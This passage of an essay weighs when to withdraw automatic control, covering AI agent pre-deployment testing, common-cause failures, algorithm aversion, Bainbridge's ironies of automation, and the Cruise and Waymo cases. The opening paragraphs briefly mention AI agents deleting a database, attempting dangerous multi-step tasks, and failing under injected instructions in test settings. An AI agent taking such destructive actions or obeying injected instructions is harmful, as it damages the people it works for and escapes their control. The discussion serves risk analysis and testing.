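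Testers of AI agents also have to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this. On records of real coding sessions, in which a judging model had found 538 types of failure, the rule took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify with 95 per cent confidence that the next session had less than a 10 per cent chance of showing a new type. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, and the method ignores severity, so a deleted database and a trivial slip each count as one type.

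The risk also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed ten tests out of ten at every step. To keep the chance of completing the task below 1 per cent, that record supports 169 real-world attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more capable in use than in the test.

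Tests that introduce one problem at a time can miss failures that appear when problems coincide. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports on 16 models working in simulated settings with hazards such as injected instructions and software faults. In runs with several hazards, 18.9 per cent of the failures had not appeared in any of the matching single-hazard runs.

### Many copies, one fault

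The owners could collect 300 system-years of evidence in three years by running 100 identical plants. This works if the plants fail independently. Common-cause failures weaken this evidence as well as the safeguards. If the plants share a program that will fail on a particular date, or in a kind of storm that comes once a decade, the 300 system-years contain only three years' worth of chances to observe that failure.

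When one program controls many plants, the same average loss can mean a much larger disaster. Suppose 100 crews run 100 plants by hand, and each crew has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of destroying its plant. Together they would lose about one plant a decade, nearly always one at a time. If one program ran all 100 plants and had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of destroying them all, the expected loss would still be a tenth of a plant per year. But the country would lose all 100 in a single afternoon, on average once every thousand years. Rescuers, experts and spare parts sufficient for one burning plant would have to be shared among 100.

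Engineers sometimes try to avoid this by having separate teams write different programs for the same job and letting the programs vote. Butler and Finelli show that the benefit depends heavily on the programs failing independently. Suppose three programs each run once a second and err once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two of them will err together about once in 100 million hours. If not, the system could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. Testing can't show whether the errors are independent, because a shared fault that is much too common to accept in an aircraft can still be too rare to appear in a century of testing.

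John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two software researchers, ran the best-known experiment on whether different versions of a program fail independently. They gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard to handle, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still found clear evidence that using different versions gives some gain in reliability over a single version.

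Identical machines have one advantage over human operators. When engineers find a fault in one machine, they can repair all of them overnight, whereas a bad habit has to be trained out of each operator separately. But this helps only if the first failure happens early and the other machines don't fail at the same time.

### When survival matters more than the mean

An expected loss treats good and bad years as if they could be added together. For an owner who would be ruined by a catastrophe, they can't, because there are no good years afterwards. The chance of getting through 50 years is (1 − p)⁵⁰:

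| Control | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected yearly loss | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 95% |
| Automatic | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 95% |
| Automatic | 1 in 500 | 30 | 90% |
| Automatic | 1 in 200 | 60 | 78% |
| Automatic | 1 in 100 | 110 | 61% |

The first and last rows have the same expected loss, but few owners with only one plant would be indifferent between them. An insurer covering hundreds of independent plants might well be, because it could pay for an occasional catastrophe and keep collecting premiums. The mean is a good guide for anyone who can absorb the worst loss, but the chance of survival is a better one for those who can't.

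The two measures disagree partly because the catastrophe is priced too low. If the destroyed plant would have earned another 100,000 over its life, the true loss is 110,000, and the break-even chance falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 550. Once the owner counts those lost earnings, they can draw much the same warning from the mean as from the survival figure. Considering survival separately is most useful where nobody can put a believable price on what would be lost.

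Judging a policy by survival can also be selfish. Suppose each minor loss at the plant is a death, and the catastrophe is 10,000 deaths. With p at 1 in 200, automatic control would save about 4,500 lives in small accidents over 50 years and cause about 2,000 more expected deaths from catastrophes. The plant's owner might still prefer manual control because the business would be likelier to survive, even though about 2,500 more people would be expected to die. The survival argument is much stronger for something on which everybody's later welfare depends than for one institution among many.

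### People who give up on a better machine

People may withdraw automatic systems because they judge them unfairly. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports evidence of this from five experiments. In several, the task was to predict how well business students had done from the information in their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions, some made their own, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next predictions or a person's.

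Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. In the first experiment, only about a quarter of them chose it, compared with well over half of those who had not seen it. Choosing the human meant less accurate forecasts, since human errors in the student task were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

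*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, reported a partial remedy. When participants could not alter a model's predictions of pupils' test scores, about a third chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentile points, about three-quarters chose to use it. A limit of two points worked nearly as well, so people seemed to want some control but not to need much.

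This is a serious objection to many withdrawals, and the calculation at the start of this section supports it. An owner who abandons the automatic plant because it has had a few of its ten minor losses makes the same mistake as the participants. But the model's errors in these experiments were ordinary. No prediction could destroy the business school, and participants could see roughly how large the errors were. The experiments provide little evidence about how to treat a system whose worst failure is a thousand times larger than anything in its record.

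A catastrophe is also much stronger evidence than a poor forecast. If the plant has a catastrophe after 50 system-years, the simplest estimate of p is 1 in 50, twice the break-even chance, and the owners have good reason to stop. If it has one after 1,000 system-years, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 1 in 210, and they should probably keep going. The owners should not treat the two cases alike, even if the damage looks the same. Showing that p is below 1 in 100 takes about 474 system-years with one failure in the record, compared with 300 with none.

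Letting people adjust the machine may win their trust, but it doesn't help against a failure that is over before they can touch the controls. It can even make matters worse if everyone assumes that a person is in charge because someone can intervene in small ways.

### A manual fallback that has decayed

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described a different problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators who no longer run a process lose the skill to run it. This happened on a small scale aboard *Los Angeles*, when her planesmen forgot how to steer. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge therefore thought the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, might require the greatest investment in training.

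An owner should therefore compare automatic control with the people available now, not with the crew of ten years ago. Suppose that after a decade of automation, manual control would bring 150 minor losses a year and a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe. The expected loss under manual control would then be 200 instead of 110, and automatic control would be preferable until p reached almost 1 in 50.

But the decay in operators' skills also makes automatic control riskier, because the same operators are supposed to step in when it fails. If they used to stop nine failures in ten and now stop only half, the expected loss from the controller that fails once in 20 years rises from 60 to 260. Bainbridge's point is therefore a better argument for practice than for either kind of control. She suggested letting operators take the controls for a short time on each shift, or using simulators where that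 was impossible, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of.

She did not expect practice to be enough for the fastest failures. She thought a plant needed a reliable automatic response where no person could respond in time, and that it should not be built without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

A sudden withdrawal can also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. An owner who finds that the crew can't run the plant manually might do better to keep automatic control at reduced output while the crew relearns.

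### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars are the hardest case for anyone who distrusts average safety figures. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

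California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state's motor vehicle department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors abandoned its robotaxi business in December 2024.

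Cruise had claimed 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. That figure measured how often its cars crashed, but the fault was in what they did afterwards. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, so the average could have kept improving with the same software until another person ended up under a car.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its cars on the road. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025, its researchers found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 39 to 99 per cent. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90 per cent over 127 million miles to September 2025. The company produced both estimates and chose the human benchmarks, but the difference is too big to dismiss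 easily.

On this evidence, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would probably have injured more people than it protected. An ordinary crash is limited to a few vehicles, so society can judge the cars by their average harm. Because serious crashes are fairly common among human drivers, tens of millions of miles are enough to measure an improvement. Removing the cars over one horrible incident would have been close to algorithm aversion.

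The evidence on deaths was weaker. If human drivers cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, as a RAND study assumed, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower. Waymo had driven less than half that by September 2025, and its cars had been in fatal crashes that other drivers appear to have caused. *CUBICS* (2026) still calls mileage alone an impractical way to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes.

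A rate per mile is also a poor guide to a fault shared by every car. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights over a large area. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and cars stood still in the junctions until the company suspended the service. This was mostly a nuisance, because a stationary car is fairly safe. A bad update that made thousands of cars accelerate would be much more dangerous, and no number of safe miles before the update could rule it out.

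The two companies therefore deserved different treatment, only partly because of their crash rates. Cruise's regulator had found a dangerous response that could recur in every Cruise car, and it no longer trusted the company's account of it. It was reasonable to suspend Cruise until it repaired the fault and gave a full account, but Cruise's failure would have been a poor reason to ban driverless cars in general.

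### When withdrawal is justified

Before withdrawing automatic control permanently, the owners of the imaginary plant should be able to show that people would be less likely to cause the catastrophe. Manual driving in Washington, for example, did little about the faulty track circuits. The owners also need some reason to think p is above the break-even chance, unless the failure would be so large and fast that they can't accept not knowing p. A frightening story about what might happen isn't enough by itself, because people can tell one about any machine or crew.

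A temporary withdrawal needs less proof, because waiting for certainty risks another failure in the meantime. Six months of manual control would cause about 45 extra minor losses at the plant. Suppose an accident suggests that p may be as high as 1 in 20. Six more months of automatic control would then add about 245 to the expected loss from catastrophes. Pausing is clearly better, and it is still better if the estimate has only a one-in-four chance of being right and the machine is otherwise no riskier than people.

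Before withdrawing automatic control permanently, though, the owners should look for a way to limit its authority. Suppose a mechanical stop on a valve would reduce the worst loss from 10,000 to 500 but increase the number of minor losses from 10 to 40 a year. The controller's expected loss is then 40 + 500 × p, which is lower than that of manual control as long as p is below about 1 in 7. Showing that p is below this limit takes roughly 21 failure-free system-years instead of 300. The owners would also have to make sure that the stop holds, but a mechanical stop is much easier to test than software.
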